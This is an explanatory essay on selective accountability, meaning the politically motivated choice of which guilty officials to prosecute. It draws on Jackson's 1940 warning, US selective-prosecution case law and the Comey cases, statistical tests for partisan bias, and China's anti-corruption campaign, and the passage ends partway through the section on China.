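# Selective accountability and the concentration of power through AI-assisted enforcement

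## How punishing real wrongdoing can concentrate power

Selective accountability is enforcement against real wrongdoing in which someone chooses the targets because of the targets' political or competitive position. For example, a president might send tax inspectors to opposition mayors, learn that those mayors did evade tax, and leave alone the mayors of his own party who evaded just as much. Or a minister might send safety inspectors only to the competitors of a company that the minister's family owns. Every finding may be true, every trial fair and every sentence ordinary. The problem is how the targets were chosen. Target selection is the decision about whom to examine, investigate or charge, as distinct from the decision about guilt. The enforcer is whoever controls target selection, which may be a person, a party, an agency or a company.

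Selective punishment is unfair to the mayors it targets, and it also concentrates power if enough rivals lose office while enough allies stay. One group gains a lasting hold on offices, resources and people's obedience, and fewer people remain who can check that group.

Political scientists usually encounter selective accountability when studying competitive authoritarianism, a term Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way introduced in 2002 for systems where elections are real but incumbents turn the state against their opponents. In an interview quoted in WNYC's *Is the U.S. slipping into 'Competitive Authoritarianism?'*, Levitsky said elected authoritarians try to make the state "both a weapon and a shield", to attack rivals and protect allies. Any modern state has powers that can be used this way. In *The Path to American Authoritarianism*, Levitsky and Way point out that officials help determine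 who is prosecuted and whose taxes are audited, and they grant that no democracy keeps politics entirely out of such decisions. With Daniel Ziblatt, they argued in *The Price of American Authoritarianism* (2026) that the second Trump administration has used the state to go after rivals and protect allies. Critics writing in American Affairs are not convinced that the concept applies to the United States. The mechanism can operate under any type of regime if an enforcer is free to choose its targets, so studying it does not require settling that dispute.

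### False charges, ordinary discretion and bias

Selective accountability punishes real wrongdoing, so it does not need the dishonest witness, forged document or pliant judge that a false charge does. Trust Radio's *Anti-corruption for 2027 election?* reports the historian Steven Pierce's point that corruption allegations in Nigeria need not be fabrications, and that the evidence matters, yet the accusations work as a "highly selective political weapon". In his account, they can serve to remove an official, for example, while similar conduct that the authorities know about continues elsewhere in government. The two abuses mix in practice, and the U4 Anti-Corruption Resource Centre, a research body in Norway, counts spurious allegations among the ways powerholders misuse anti-corruption work. They need different remedies, however, because a better trial exposes a false charge but does nothing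 about a true one brought for a bad reason.

Ordinary discretion is harder to distinguish from selective enforcement, because every enforcer with a limited budget has to leave some offenders alone. A prosecutor who starts with the largest frauds, or those with the best evidence, is choosing targets legitimately. Choosing them for partisan advantage is different. Green and Roiphe (2025) argue in *Under Political Pressure* that American prosecutors have a legal obligation, not just a professional custom, to keep partisan advantage out of charging decisions. A case that brings down a politician is not selective for that reason alone. If the prosecutor would have charged someone of the opposite allegiance for the same offence on the same evidence, the choice was ordinary discretion, whatever its effect on the next election.

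Bias without a political aim can also produce a lopsided list of defendants. Tokson (2025) notes in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* that facial recognition in the United States has been less accurate for people who are Black, East Asian, American Indian or female, and police have arrested people whom the software misidentified. These arrests are a serious wrong, but they need not benefit any office-holder. Uneven enforcement among politicians can also have many causes, and the review article *Convicting Politicians for Corruption* lists partisanship, the costs of enforcement, and prosecutors' professional ethos and institutional capacity. A list of defendants from one party is therefore a reason to investigate further, and courts and statisticians have tests for doing so.

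### Jackson's warning

Robert H. Jackson, then US Attorney General and later a Supreme Court justice, gave the classic statement of the danger on 1 April 1940, three months into the job. He was speaking to the US Attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors of the country's districts. Jackson's predecessor, Frank Murphy, had run the Justice Department politically and for his own glory, according to *The Federal Prosecutor (1940)* (2024) from The Jackson List, a website about Jackson's life.

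The Jackson List's *The Federal Prosecutor in 1940 and in Hope Even Today* (2026) reprints the speech in full. Jackson said that even ten times the Justice Department's staff could not reach every probable violation of federal law, and that a police force that strictly enforced the traffic code would arrest half the drivers on any given morning. Prosecutors therefore have to choose their cases, and he said they should choose those where the offence is most flagrant, the public harm greatest and the proof most certain. But a prosecutor who can choose cases can also choose defendants. The prosecutor's most dangerous power, in Jackson's words, is that "he will pick people that he thinks he should get". The law books contain so many crimes that a prosecutor has a fair chance of finding at least a technical violation by almost anyone. Investigation then becomes a matter of "picking the man and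 then searching the law books", and the real crime becomes being unpopular with the governing group, holding the wrong political views or standing in the prosecutor's way.

Jackson's worry extended beyond selective accountability to personal spite and the persecution of unpopular groups. But he was thinking largely of technical violations, where the motive is easy to see because the charge is petty. The motive is much harder to see when the target really did embezzle millions, because the case was worth bringing anyway. Jackson also held that prosecutors should enforce federal law whether or not it "makes or breaks local politicians".

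His remedy was good character, by which he meant a sense of fair play that he thought impossible to define. Written guidance came later, when the department published the first version of the *Principles of Federal Prosecution* in 1980. Hagan Scotten's *Principles Over the Principles* recounts that Merrick Garland, who invoked the speech as Attorney General in 2024, had worked on that version.

### The argument and its premises

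Jackson was mostly concerned with the defendant. Carried over to the balance of power, his reasoning comes to four premises:

1. Offences are common among office-holders.
2. The enforcer can pursue only a few of the offenders.
3. The enforcer decides which ones.
4. Investigation and conviction cost people their posts, their money or their nerve, so the decision changes who holds power.

If all four hold, an enforcer can shift power by choosing among the guilty, and never has to invent anything.

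Offences are much more common in some places than in others, and leaders can influence how common they are. In an article for Good Authority, *The Trump administration wasn't rooting out corruption in Ukraine* (2019), the political scientist Keith Darden described secret recordings from the office of Leonid Kuchma, Ukraine's president around the turn of the century. They showed the president and his subordinates monitoring, encouraging and partly controlling bribery, embezzlement and self-dealing in state contracts. A ruler who encourages graft also increases the number of officials who can later be prosecuted for real offences. Where office-holders are mostly honest, the enforcer soon runs out of true charges and has to bring false ones, which a decent court can catch.

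Enforcement falls short almost everywhere. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) attributes this to the bounded rationality and limited administrative capacity of human organisations, which detect and punish only some wrongdoing.

Countries differ most in who controls the choice of targets. Ukraine's prosecutor general had the exclusive right to bring criminal charges, so whoever controlled that official could choose targets from the entire elite. Jackson, by contrast, told the district prosecutors that a centralised Justice Department ought not to take over their responsibility, though he accepted some central control for the sake of uniformity. There can be honest reasons to centralise. In August 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) opened a National Fraud Detection Center, where prosecutors lead a team drawn from the FBI, the tax authorities and many inspectors general. Its reason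 was that people who defraud several programmes escape agencies that each see only one. That argument is sound as far as it goes, but this kind of pooling also means that fewer people control how criminal leads are generated.

A conviction does not always shift power. If the convicted official's party names the successor, the party keeps the post.

### How the choice turns into power

Punishing real wrongdoing concentrates power most plainly when it removes rivals. In *Staying Out of Trouble*, Buckley, Reuter and colleagues (2020) collected all arrests of municipal leaders in Russia's 221 largest cities between 2002 and 2018, and found that opposition mayors were four times more likely to be arrested. According to the University of Bremen's *New Publication in Comparative Political Studies*, police arrested 10% of all the mayors and 32% of those from the opposition. Opposition mayors may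 have broken the law more often, a possibility that a study of Pakistan better accounts for. The economist Bakhtawar Ali studied opposition politicians charged in the country's anti-corruption courts and found that those who had narrowly won their elections were more likely to be convicted than those who had narrowly lost. Luck decides much of the result in a close race, so the two groups should be about equally guilty on average, and the difference between them is that the winners hold power.

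The Russian data also show a limit to selective enforcement. Mayors on both sides who had won by large margins were less likely to be arrested, which Buckley and colleagues attribute to these officials' political capital and the backlash their arrest can cause. An enforcer who fears that backlash will go after weaker rivals first.

When an official is removed for wrongdoing, someone has to fill the post. Amick, Bukovansky and Liu contend that in Indonesia, major corruption charges against prominent members of the governing coalition are more likely before a presidential election, because the government can then replace rivals in its own ranks with loyal allies. Since the target is a troublesome partner rather than the opposition, a count of defendants by party could look even-handed while the president's own faction gains.

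Threats of prosecution reach many more people than prosecutions do, because each trial occupies investigators for months, while a file can be kept without further work. Darden (2008), in *The Integrity of Corrupt States*, drew on evidence from 132 countries and a close study of Ukraine to argue that graft can strengthen a state's chain of command when leaders track it and allow it as informal payment for compliance. In Darden's account, law enforcement bodies under President Kuchma kept records of the elite's crimes and could use them against anyone who showed disloyalty or took too large a share. Transparency rules can also supply such files. According to an analysis in Russia.Post, nearly all full-time Russian officials, who number in the millions, have had to declare their income and assets since 2008, down to bank account numbers, and much of this information stays secret. Because the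 state holds such material on practically every official, its existence cannot explain the timing of charges. The first explanation the analysis offers is punishment for disloyalty.

A threat works only if obedience brings safety. A reprieve provides that safety by dropping, closing or stalling a case without a finding of innocence. Darden thought the power to withhold charges mattered more than the power to bring them, because it let the prosecutor general give a corrupt but loyal elite immunity in practice. President Petro Poroshenko took office in 2014 after a revolution against that system. Foreign governments pressed him to dismiss his prosecutor general, Viktor Shokin, for failing to prosecute corruption. He replaced Shokin with Yuri Lutsenko, who led the president's party in parliament and had no law degree, and there were still no high-level corruption prosecutions.

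Selective prosecution wins more public approval when the charges are true. Voters who have watched officials steal for years are glad to see a guilty one on trial, and opponents who object find themselves defending a thief. CIPE's *Politicizing Anti-Corruption Campaigns* describes Xi Jinping's campaign in China as an effort to reform both the Communist Party and its image among the population. It also raises the question, often lost amid public approval, of why a campaign targets one individual or firm and not another. Approval also comes from abroad. Ali's *Travesty of Justice* notes that international organisations and media outlets continue to praise anti-corruption campaigns despite accounts of their abuse.

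### A worked example

Suppose a government has 100 posts, 50 held by the enforcer's loyalists and 50 by rivals. In each group, 30 people are provably guilty of a serious offence. The enforcer has enough staff to bring 20 cases, and every case ends in a correct conviction and an empty post.

The number of loyalists afterwards is the original 50, minus those convicted, plus the vacancies filled by loyalists. Even-handed selection convicts ten from each side. If the two sides then share the 20 vacancies equally, the number of loyalists stays at 50 (50 − 10 + 10). If the enforcer fills all 20 with loyalists, it rises to 60 (50 − 10 + 20). When the enforcer pursues only rivals, no loyalists are convicted, so the number rises to 60 (50 + 10) if the vacancies are shared equally and 70 (50 + 20) if loyalists fill them all.

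| Loyalists after 20 true convictions | The two sides share the vacancies | The enforcer fills the vacancies |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cases against each side | 50 | 60 |
| All 20 cases against rivals | 60 | 70 |

Everyone convicted is guilty in all four outcomes, so an auditor who reopened the 20 files could not tell the outcomes apart by checking each defendant's guilt.

An enforcer who selects defendants fairly but controls appointments reaches 60, the same outcome as one who selects unfairly but does not control appointments. Power can therefore shift even when the list of defendants is carefully balanced. If the posts were seats in a legislature that needs two thirds to amend the constitution, only the outcome of 70, which combines unfair selection with control of appointments, would be enough.

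The table doesn't include the effect of threats. After 20 cases against rivals, two thirds of the guilty rivals have lost their posts, and the remaining ten have watched it happen. If those ten change sides to save themselves, the 70 becomes 80 without another trial.

The result also depends on the base rate, the share of each group that has committed the offence. At 10%, five people on each side would be guilty. The enforcer would have more than enough staff to pursue all ten, and an enforcer who pursued only the five rivals would end with at most 55 loyalists.

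The limit of 20 cases represents the human labour of reading ledgers, tracing payments and writing up files, much of which AI systems can now do. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) reports that 12 agencies are testing software from the start-up Longeye that lets detectives search hours of jail phone calls, interviews and police footage for evidence, and that San Francisco's police are piloting a tool that writes first drafts of reports on lower-level cases. An officer must review such drafts, as the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* explains. Other products combine several steps. In Penlink's CoAnalyst360, launched in 2026, several AI agents split up an investigative task, query databases and produce a report, according to BriefGlance's summary of the launch, *Penlink's New AI 'Co-Analyst'* (2026). The FBI uses AI to identify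 threats and act on them faster, its deputy director said in CBS News' *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says*. AI can also widen the pool of possible defendants. Tokson expects that pervasive surveillance could yield grounds for arresting almost any resident of an area for something like speeding or jaywalking, which would make Jackson's "almost anyone" literally true. Whether AI also chooses the targets depends on what officials permit. Kolt foresees agents that detect fraud and tax evasion and that may, in time, receive the discretion to decide which laws to enforce and against whom.

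### Do the guilty have a complaint?

A defender of one-sided prosecutions can accept everything in the worked example and still ask who has been wronged. An embezzler who complains that others got away with it should get little sympathy, at least on the question of what he deserves. He took the money, his sentence fits the theft, and he is no less guilty because another thief escaped.

Selectively punishing real wrongdoers is objectionable partly because of how it affects other people. Citizens have an interest in a law that treats like cases alike, and voters have an interest in keeping a real choice of who governs them. Darden quotes a saying he attributes to Óscar Benavides, president of Peru in the 1930s: "for my friends, anything. For my enemies, the law". Even if all those enemies are criminals, the saying describes a country where the law binds only one side.

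The guilty also have a complaint, though a narrower one. With even-handed selection in the example, each guilty official runs a risk of 20 in 60, or one in three, whatever side he is on. When the enforcer pursues only rivals, a guilty rival's risk is 20 in 30 and a guilty loyalist's is zero. A guilty rival cannot undo his theft but can remove the risk by changing sides, so the enforcer is using the theft to punish disloyalty. The objection also assumes that everyone selected is guilty, which nobody knows when the selection is made. Jackson pointed out that a prosecutor can have a citizen investigated amid public statements, obtain an indictment on a one-sided account and then dismiss the case before trial, so that the defence never gets a hearing.

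### Is some accountability better than none?

The other objection, which is more practical and in some countries stronger, is that the prosecutions still removed 20 thieves from office. If the enforcer would never have prosecuted his own side, the alternative to these one-sided cases was no cases at all, and it seems perverse to prefer that. There is good evidence that scrutiny reduces corruption. Ali cites several studies, though they examined information campaigns, auditing and media exposure, not prosecutions aimed at one party.

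The objection may well be right for a single round of cases, but over several rounds, whether it holds depends on what the remaining officials learn. Loyalists learn that theft is safe as long as they stay loyal, and if the ruler pays them through graft, the prosecutions help to keep that system in place. Darden concluded of Ukraine that selective prosecution "is precisely what keeps these countries corrupt". That is probably too strong as a general rule. The U4 Anti-Corruption Resource Centre observes that in some countries the control of corruption has apparently improved while the quality of democracy has stagnated or declined. Where that happens, the objector is defending a real trade-off between reducing theft and preserving freedom.

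Whether selective punishment concentrates power depends largely on whether the enforcer can lose office. Where parties alternate in power, each may prosecute the other's crooks, and after a few elections both sides will have answered for a fair share of their wrongdoing. Partisan prosecutions would then achieve some of what impartial ones would. But this only works if rivals are still strong enough to win, and an enforcer who has gone from holding 50 posts to holding 70 has made their return less likely.

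## How selective enforcement is proved in court and in data

A defendant in an American court who believes a prosecutor chose him for his politics can raise a claim of selective prosecution before trial. The claim challenges the prosecutor's reason for bringing the charge, so he can make it even if he is guilty. Statisticians instead examine many cases at once and try to infer how the prosecutor chose them. Both approaches are difficult because the most important evidence concerns people whom prosecutors never charged, and those people leave few records.

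### From Yick Wo to Wayte

The Supreme Court accepted a claim of selective enforcement in Yick Wo v. Hopkins (1886). San Francisco required a permit to run a laundry in a wooden building, and it rejected 200 Chinese applicants but approved 80 non-Chinese applicants with similar laundries. Because everyone had to apply, it was easy to see whom the city had favoured. Ah Sin, a Chinese man held under a San Francisco gambling ordinance, had no such record of applications to use as evidence. He alleged that the city enforced the ordinance only against Chinese people, but he lost in 1905 because he had not alleged that people who were not Chinese were also breaking it.

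Oyler v. Boles (1962) concerned a West Virginia law that allowed life sentences for repeat offenders, which prosecutors used against only some of those eligible. The Supreme Court held that a prosecutor may knowingly enforce a law selectively unless the choice rests on an unjustifiable standard such as race or religion. In Wayte v. United States (1985), David Wayte had refused to register for the military draft and had written to officials to tell them so. The government was prosecuting only men who reported themselves or whom others reported, so most defendants were outspoken opponents of the draft. Wayte lost because he had to show that the policy had both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose, and the Court held that foreseeing that a policy will fall on protesters does not amount to adopting it to punish them. An enforcer who acts only on complaints can therefore defend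 a lopsided list of defendants by pointing to the method that produced it.

### United States v. Armstrong

In April 1992 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged a man named Armstrong and several others with dealing crack cocaine. Informants had bought 124.3 grams from the group on seven occasions and had seen its members carrying guns. The defendants, who were Black, said prosecutors had selected them because of their race. Their main evidence was a finding by a paralegal at the federal public defender's office that the defendant was Black in all 24 crack cases the office closed in 1991.

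The trial judge thought this called for an explanation. She ordered the prosecutors to list three years of cases that combined cocaine and firearms charges, give the race of each defendant, and explain how they had decided whom to charge. They refused, and she dismissed the case. The Supreme Court considered only whether the defendants had presented enough evidence to see the government's files.

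Rehnquist (1996), in *United States v. Armstrong*, held for the Court that the defendants had not shown enough to obtain the prosecutors' files. To get them, a defendant needs some evidence of both discriminatory effect and discriminatory intent. To establish effect, he must make a credible showing that prosecutors did not charge similarly situated people of another race, meaning people who did much the same thing and whom prosecutors could have charged on much the same evidence. The defendants' list of 24 cases named no such person. They also offered a drug counsellor's remark that as many white people as minority people used and dealt crack, and a defence lawyer's recollection that many non-Black dealers faced charges in state court instead. Rehnquist dismissed both as hearsay and anecdote. He justified the high bar partly on the grounds that discovery, the process by which one side obtains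 the other's documents, takes up prosecutors' time and may reveal their strategy.

The rule is nearly circular, because a defendant needs the comparison to get the files and often needs the files to make the comparison. Rehnquist thought the defendants could have managed it by looking for people of other races whom California had prosecuted for the same conduct and whom federal officers knew about but had not charged. That might work for street dealing, where state and federal prosecutors handle the same crimes and the state's court records are open. It works much less well for corruption. If an enforcer never opens an inquiry into an ally, nobody collects the bank records or interviews the contractor, so a rival on trial cannot show that the evidence against the ally would have been as good. If the enforcer opened an inquiry and then closed it, the best comparison available would be the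 closed file, which the prosecutor holds.

Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, agreed that the defendants had not established a right to the files, but thought the judge was entitled to ask for an explanation. The government had given her a list of more than 3,500 drug defendants and the names of 11 people it had prosecuted for crack who were not Black, all of them members of other minorities. Stevens thought she could draw her own conclusions from the absence of white defendants.

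Stevens and Rehnquist also disagreed about statistics. The lower court had presumed that people of all races commit all types of crime. Rehnquist replied that more than 90% of the people sentenced for crack trafficking in 1994 were Black. Stevens objected that this figure counts convictions, so selective prosecution would produce the same pattern, and that the right comparison is with the people who commit the crime. He was right about the comparison, but his own figures didn't make it either, because they compared convicted traffickers with users. He noted that white people made up 65% of those who had used crack but only 4% of those convicted in federal court of trafficking it.

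The U.S. Supreme Court applied the *Armstrong* rule again in *United States v. Bass* (2002). It reversed a discovery order won by a defendant facing the death penalty because his national figures on race and capital charges did not concern similarly situated people. In a footnote to *Armstrong*, however, Rehnquist declined to decide whether a defendant needs a comparison with similarly situated people when prosecutors directly admit a discriminatory purpose.

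### Vindictive prosecution

A defendant can avoid the comparison by claiming vindictive prosecution, which JURIST's *Charges against formerly deported Kilmar Abgreo Garcia dismissed as vindictive prosecution* (2026) defines as prosecution in retaliation for exercising a legal right. In Blackledge v. Perry (1974), a prisoner convicted of a minor assault used his right to a new trial, and the prosecutor responded by charging the same conduct as a felony. The Supreme Court ruled for the prisoner even though he had pleaded guilty to the felony, so a defendant who did what the prosecutor alleges can still win.

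A defendant can prove vindictive prosecution in two ways. The first is to show actual vindictiveness. In the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia and the Carolinas, this means showing that the prosecutor acted out of genuine animus towards the defendant and would not have brought the charge without it. The second is to show circumstances that make vindictiveness realistically likely. The government must then justify its conduct with objective evidence. Courts seldom presume vindictiveness from decisions made before trial, because a prosecutor who adds charges at that stage may have learned more about the case.

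The doctrine covers only part of selective accountability. A president who prosecutes rivals to give their posts to his own people may bear them no ill will, and may not be responding to anything they said or did.

### Comey and other cases of 2025 and 2026

Such claims had rarely succeeded when the second Trump administration began. Donald Trump and Hunter Biden had both made them and failed, according to PolitiFact. James Comey, the FBI director Trump fired in 2017, has since faced three federal cases.

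In September 2025 a grand jury in Virginia indicted James Comey over testimony he gave to the Senate in 2020. Trump had just replaced the US attorney there, who opposed the charges, with Lindsey Halligan, who had never worked as a prosecutor. Comey argued in *Motion and Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2025) that the prosecution was vindictive and selective. The court never ruled on that argument. In November, with the vindictiveness motions still pending (Fortune, 2025), Judge Cameron Currie dismissed the case, along with one against New York's attorney general, Letitia James, because Halligan's appointment was invalid. Otherwise, Currie wrote, the government could "send any private citizen off the street" to obtain an indictment (Bloomberg Government, *James Comey, Letitia James Charges Dismissed by US Judge*).

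Dismissing a case because the prosecutor was invalidly appointed does not address the choice of defendant, and a properly appointed prosecutor could make the same choice again. Currie's order allowed for new indictments, although Talking Points Memo's *Comey and James Cases Dismissed Over Halligan's Invalid Appointment* points out that the time limit for charging Comey had expired, which may protect him. The government appealed, and at the Fourth Circuit hearing two of the three judges seemed to agree that the appointment had made the indictments invalid, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*.

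The next case began in May 2025, when Comey posted a photograph of seashells arranged to read "86 47". "Eighty-six" is slang for getting rid of something, and Trump is the 47th president. Nearly a year later, a grand jury in North Carolina indicted Comey on two felony charges, treating the post as a threat. In Comey's *Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2026), his lawyers argue that the Secret Service decided against a full investigation soon after the post, and that the government cites no evidence gathered in the ten months before the indictment. They say officials revived the matter only after the Virginia case collapsed. They also quote a September 2025 post in which Trump, calling for prosecutions, wrote "JUSTICE MUST BE SERVED, NOW!!!" They present this as a direct admission, and if it is one, the case raises the question that *Armstrong* left open.

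Prosecutors deny that the case is vindictive. They say Trump's post was not a direct order, and PBS reports that they doubt Comey's account of coming across the shells on a walk. The local US attorney swore that he alone decided to seek the indictment and felt no pressure.

Even if that is true, the judge still has to decide whose motive counts. Several appeals courts accept that a prosecution can be vindictive if someone with animus induced an honest prosecutor to bring it, which lawyers call the stalking-horse theory. The government argues that the Fourth Circuit has never adopted it. For selective accountability, this may be the most important legal question in the case, because the person who chooses the target is often not the person who signs the indictment. If only the signer's motive counts, a president can act on a vindictive motive through a subordinate who doesn't share it. The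 case was still pending in late October, when Roberts (2026) wrote in *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case* that it might well go to trial.

Kilmar Abrego Garcia, who is not a politician, won a vindictiveness claim in 2026. He had sued the government after it wrongly deported him to El Salvador. Michigan Public's *Federal judge dismisses criminal charges against Kilmar Abrego Garcia* (2026) reports that the Justice Department reopened an investigation into a 2022 traffic stop after a judge ordered the administration to facilitate his return, and then charged him with human smuggling. Judge Waverly Crenshaw dismissed the charges in May 2026. He found that the government would not have brought them if Abrego Garcia had not won his lawsuit, and that the actions of Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, had tainted the investigation. Crenshaw's opinion quoted Robert Jackson's warning about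 prosecutors who pick people rather than cases, according to Washington Examiner's *Judge dismisses human smuggling charges against Kilmar Abrego Garcia* (2026). The proof lay largely in the order of events, since officials had closed the investigation, lost in court and then reopened it. The government has appealed.

The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group under federal indictment in Alabama, had less evidence. Comey's lawyers, who had reason to distinguish the case from their own, say the judge there accepted in August 2026 that a superior's motive can count. But the group had not connected its criticism of the administration to the indictment, and none of the pre-indictment Trump statements it cited were about the group.

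On 26 October prosecutors accused Comey of sharing national defence information in 2016 (Deese, 2026, *James Comey charged in national defense information leak case*). Four days later a judge put off deciding whether to dismiss what Tucker and Kunzelman call a placeholder case (*Judge puts off decision in Comey case as prosecutors pursue new indictment*). On 2 November a judge threw out a case in which prosecutors alleged that two former FBI officials had lied to Congress on matters concerning Hunter Biden. The judge accused the Justice Department of "weaponization" and was "deeply troubled" by its mistakes and haste (Lucas, 2026, *Judge accuses DOJ of 'weaponization,' tosses case against ex-FBI officials*).

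Abrego Garcia had a dated paper trail, and Comey has years of the president's public statements. A more discreet enforcer would leave neither, so the evidence would have to come from the pattern of cases.

### What a count of defendants can show

Suppose a prosecutor brings ten corruption cases and at least nine of the defendants belong to the opposition. Whether this is suspicious depends on what share of the guilty belong to the opposition. If half of them do, and the prosecutor ignores party, each case is like a coin toss. Ten cases then have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and 11 of those include nine or more opposition defendants (ten with exactly nine and one with all ten), so the chance is about 1%.

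If rivals make up a share *p* of the guilty and ten defendants are chosen from the guilty at random, the chance that at least nine are rivals is 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰. When 80% of the guilty are rivals, the chance is about 38%, so such a list of defendants would not be unusual.

| Rivals' share of the guilty | Chance of at least 9 rivals in 10 cases |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 15% |
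| 80% | 38% |

Rivals could make up 80% of the guilty without being any less honest than loyalists. A party that runs most of the big cities has more officials who award contracts, so it would have more guilty officials even if the rate of guilt were the same on both sides. The rates may also differ, and they are very hard to measure because they include people nobody has caught.

Collecting more cases only helps rule out chance, and how likely a result is by chance depends on what share of the guilty are rivals. If rivals are 80% of the guilty, 90 or more rivals in 100 cases would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, but if they are 90% of the guilty, it would happen more often than not. The cases also have to be separate decisions, and ten people charged over one bribery scheme are closer to one decision than to ten.

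Even the 1% figure can mislead if a critic calculates it for a district chosen because it was the most lopsided in the country. The United States has 94 federal judicial districts. If rivals were half the guilty everywhere and each district brought ten cases without regard to party, about one district would still be expected to charge nine or more rivals by chance.

### The outcome test

The outcome test avoids the problem of the missing base rate by comparing only people who were charged, using the results of their cases. The economist Gary Becker suggested the idea for bank lending. If a bank demands more of minority applicants, those it accepts should default less often. Likewise, a prosecutor who charges rivals on weak evidence, but allies only on overwhelming evidence, should convict a smaller share of the rivals charged.

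The test's main flaw is that it compares average conviction rates, while bias lies in the threshold, the weakest case the prosecutor is willing to bring. Suppose a fair prosecutor charges anyone with at least a 60% chance of conviction. Among loyalists, ten cases have a 60% chance and 20 have a 90% chance, so the average is 80%. Among rivals, 20 cases have a 60% chance and ten have a 90% chance, so the average is 70%. The test suggests bias against rivals, though the prosecutor applied the same threshold to both groups.

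It can also miss real bias. Suppose another prosecutor charges rivals when the chance of conviction is at least 60%, but charges loyalists only when it is at least 80%. Ten of the rivals' cases are at 60% and 20 are at 90%, for an average of 80%. The loyalists' cases are all at either 60% or 80%, and the prosecutor drops the weaker ones, so those that remain also average 80%. The averages match even though the prosecutor charged rivals in 60% cases and dropped equally strong cases against loyalists.

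The test also fails to detect the simplest kind of selective accountability. In the earlier example of 100 posts, every guilty official was equally easy to convict, and the enforcer pursued only rivals. All 20 cases succeeded, and there were no cases against loyalists for comparison.

### Partisan bias in federal corruption cases

The political scientist Sanford Gordon applied this reasoning to American corruption cases in *Assessing Partisan Bias in Federal Public Corruption Prosecutions* (2009), after the Bush administration's dismissal of several US attorneys raised suspicions of political interference. Gordon modelled officials deciding whether to be corrupt and a prosecutor deciding whom to charge. A biased prosecutor is willing to bring weaker cases against opponents, so opponents who are charged should receive lower sentences on average than defendants from the prosecutor's own party.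 Lighter sentences for opponents therefore suggest that the prosecutor is biased against them.

Gordon collected data on federal corruption prosecutions under Bill Clinton and George W. Bush and found evidence of partisan bias under both. Further evidence led him to think that the results might understate the bias under Bush and overstate it under Clinton. Comparing presidents from different parties makes the finding more convincing. If Democrats tended to commit smaller offences, they would get lighter sentences whoever was president, whereas bias should favour one party under Clinton and the other under Bush. The comparison doesn't remove the problem of averages, however, because the mix of cases can also change with the president, since officials who expect hostile prosecutors may steal less or hide it better.

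*Tipping the Scales?* (2017), a working paper by Brendan Nyhan and Marit Rehavi, examines the timing of charges in federal corruption cases. Each party's share of the guilty may be unknown, but it should not jump on election day, so it is hard to attribute a change in the party mix of new defendants around an election to a change in that share. Nyhan and Rehavi found that defendants from the party opposed to the president were more likely than those from the president's party to be charged just before an election rather than just after it.

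This is evidence of a different bias from the one Gordon tested for. If prosecutors only change the timing of cases, rushing those against opponents and delaying those against allies until after the election, the same people eventually face charges, but voters will have heard about only one party's cases when they vote.

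## China's anti-corruption campaign since 2012

Xi Jinping started an anti-corruption campaign almost immediately after becoming general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party in November 2012, and it is still going. According to official figures cited in Qian and Tang's *Tackling Corruption through Top-Down Political Campaigns* (2024), the campaign caught more than four million officials between 2013 and 2021, including 392 at provincial level or above. The party calls its senior targets "tigers" and its junior ones "flies". Scholars have argued from the beginning over whether Xi wanted to clean up the party or to control it, and the evidence suggests he has done some of both.

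Conditions in 2012 suited selective accountability well. Qian and Tang cite estimates that at least half of Chinese officials in the early 2000s took part in some form of corruption, and that a corrupt official's chance of prosecution was below 3%. According to Zhu and Zhang's *Weapons of the Powerful* (2016), the offence is also broad enough that it can cover sums as small as 5,000 yuan, and even dishonesty or adultery.

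### Inspectors first, courts afterwards

The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the party's internal watchdog, handles corruption cases with its local branches. Its authority comes from party membership. Almost every senior official is a party member, and members must obey their superiors.

Inspectors follow up a tip and gather evidence. If they find enough, they detain the official at a secret location and question him, with no access to colleagues, family or a lawyer. In the campaign's early years this detention was called *shuanggui*, or "two requires", because the official had to answer questions at a required time and place. The party then reaches its own verdict and may expel him. State prosecutors receive the file only after that, then prepare an indictment and take it to court. Chinese law barred the police from holding a suspect for more than 48 hours, but Qian and Tang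 explain that the limit did not apply to the inspectors, who worked for the party, not the state. Some inspectors reportedly beat suspects or deprived them of sleep to make them confess, and a few suspects died.

Inspectors are usually convinced of a person's guilt before they detain him, and the courts then agree. *Personal Ties, Meritocracy, and China's Anti-Corruption Campaign* (Lorentzen and Lu, 2018) found no announced investigation that ended in dropped charges or exoneration. An official's fate therefore depends on whether the inspectors open a case. With a conviction rate this close to 100%, the outcome test cannot detect selective enforcement. Outsiders also have to take guilt largely on trust, because no defence lawyer has seriously tested the evidence.

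Local party secretaries used to have great influence over whom to investigate, because they controlled the local inspectors' pay and promotions. A retired politician quoted by Qian and Tang compared this to using the left hand to restrain the right. Under Xi, much of this control moved to Beijing. Central inspection teams now visit provinces, ministries and state companies without advance notice. Carothers (2021) counts 297 such inspections in Xi's first five-year term, 3.6 times as many as in the five years before. The teams reportedly supplied leads for more than half of the investigations into leading officials. In 2018 the National Supervision Commission, a new state body that shares an office with the party's inspectors, extended the inspectors' authority to tens of millions of state employees, many outside the party. The inspectors also absorbed a fifth of the staff of the country's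 prosecutors' offices.

Centralising had a legitimate purpose, because local inspectors could not investigate their own bosses. But it also let a small group around Xi choose the important targets.

### The network of fallen officials

To study the campaign's first wave, Lorentzen and Lu collected every investigation that the commission announced on its website between November 2012 and September 2015. They then searched party documents, court papers and news reports for connections among the more than 1,000 people named. Chinese journalists usually cannot report the misdeeds of senior officials, but once the party has condemned someone, they can publish what they know, including who his patron was.

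The result was a map of patrons and clients. Lorentzen and Lu ranked everyone on it with PageRank, an algorithm designed for ranking web pages. An official scores highly if he has many clients, and higher still if those clients have many clients of their own. One connected group of 162 officials sat at the centre, and it included most of the campaign's prominent victims. At the top were three men:

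- Zhou Yongkang, a former security chief and the first member of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's highest ruling body, ever to face formal corruption charges.
- Ling Jihua, a close adviser to Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao.
- Su Rong, a former party secretary of Jiangxi province.

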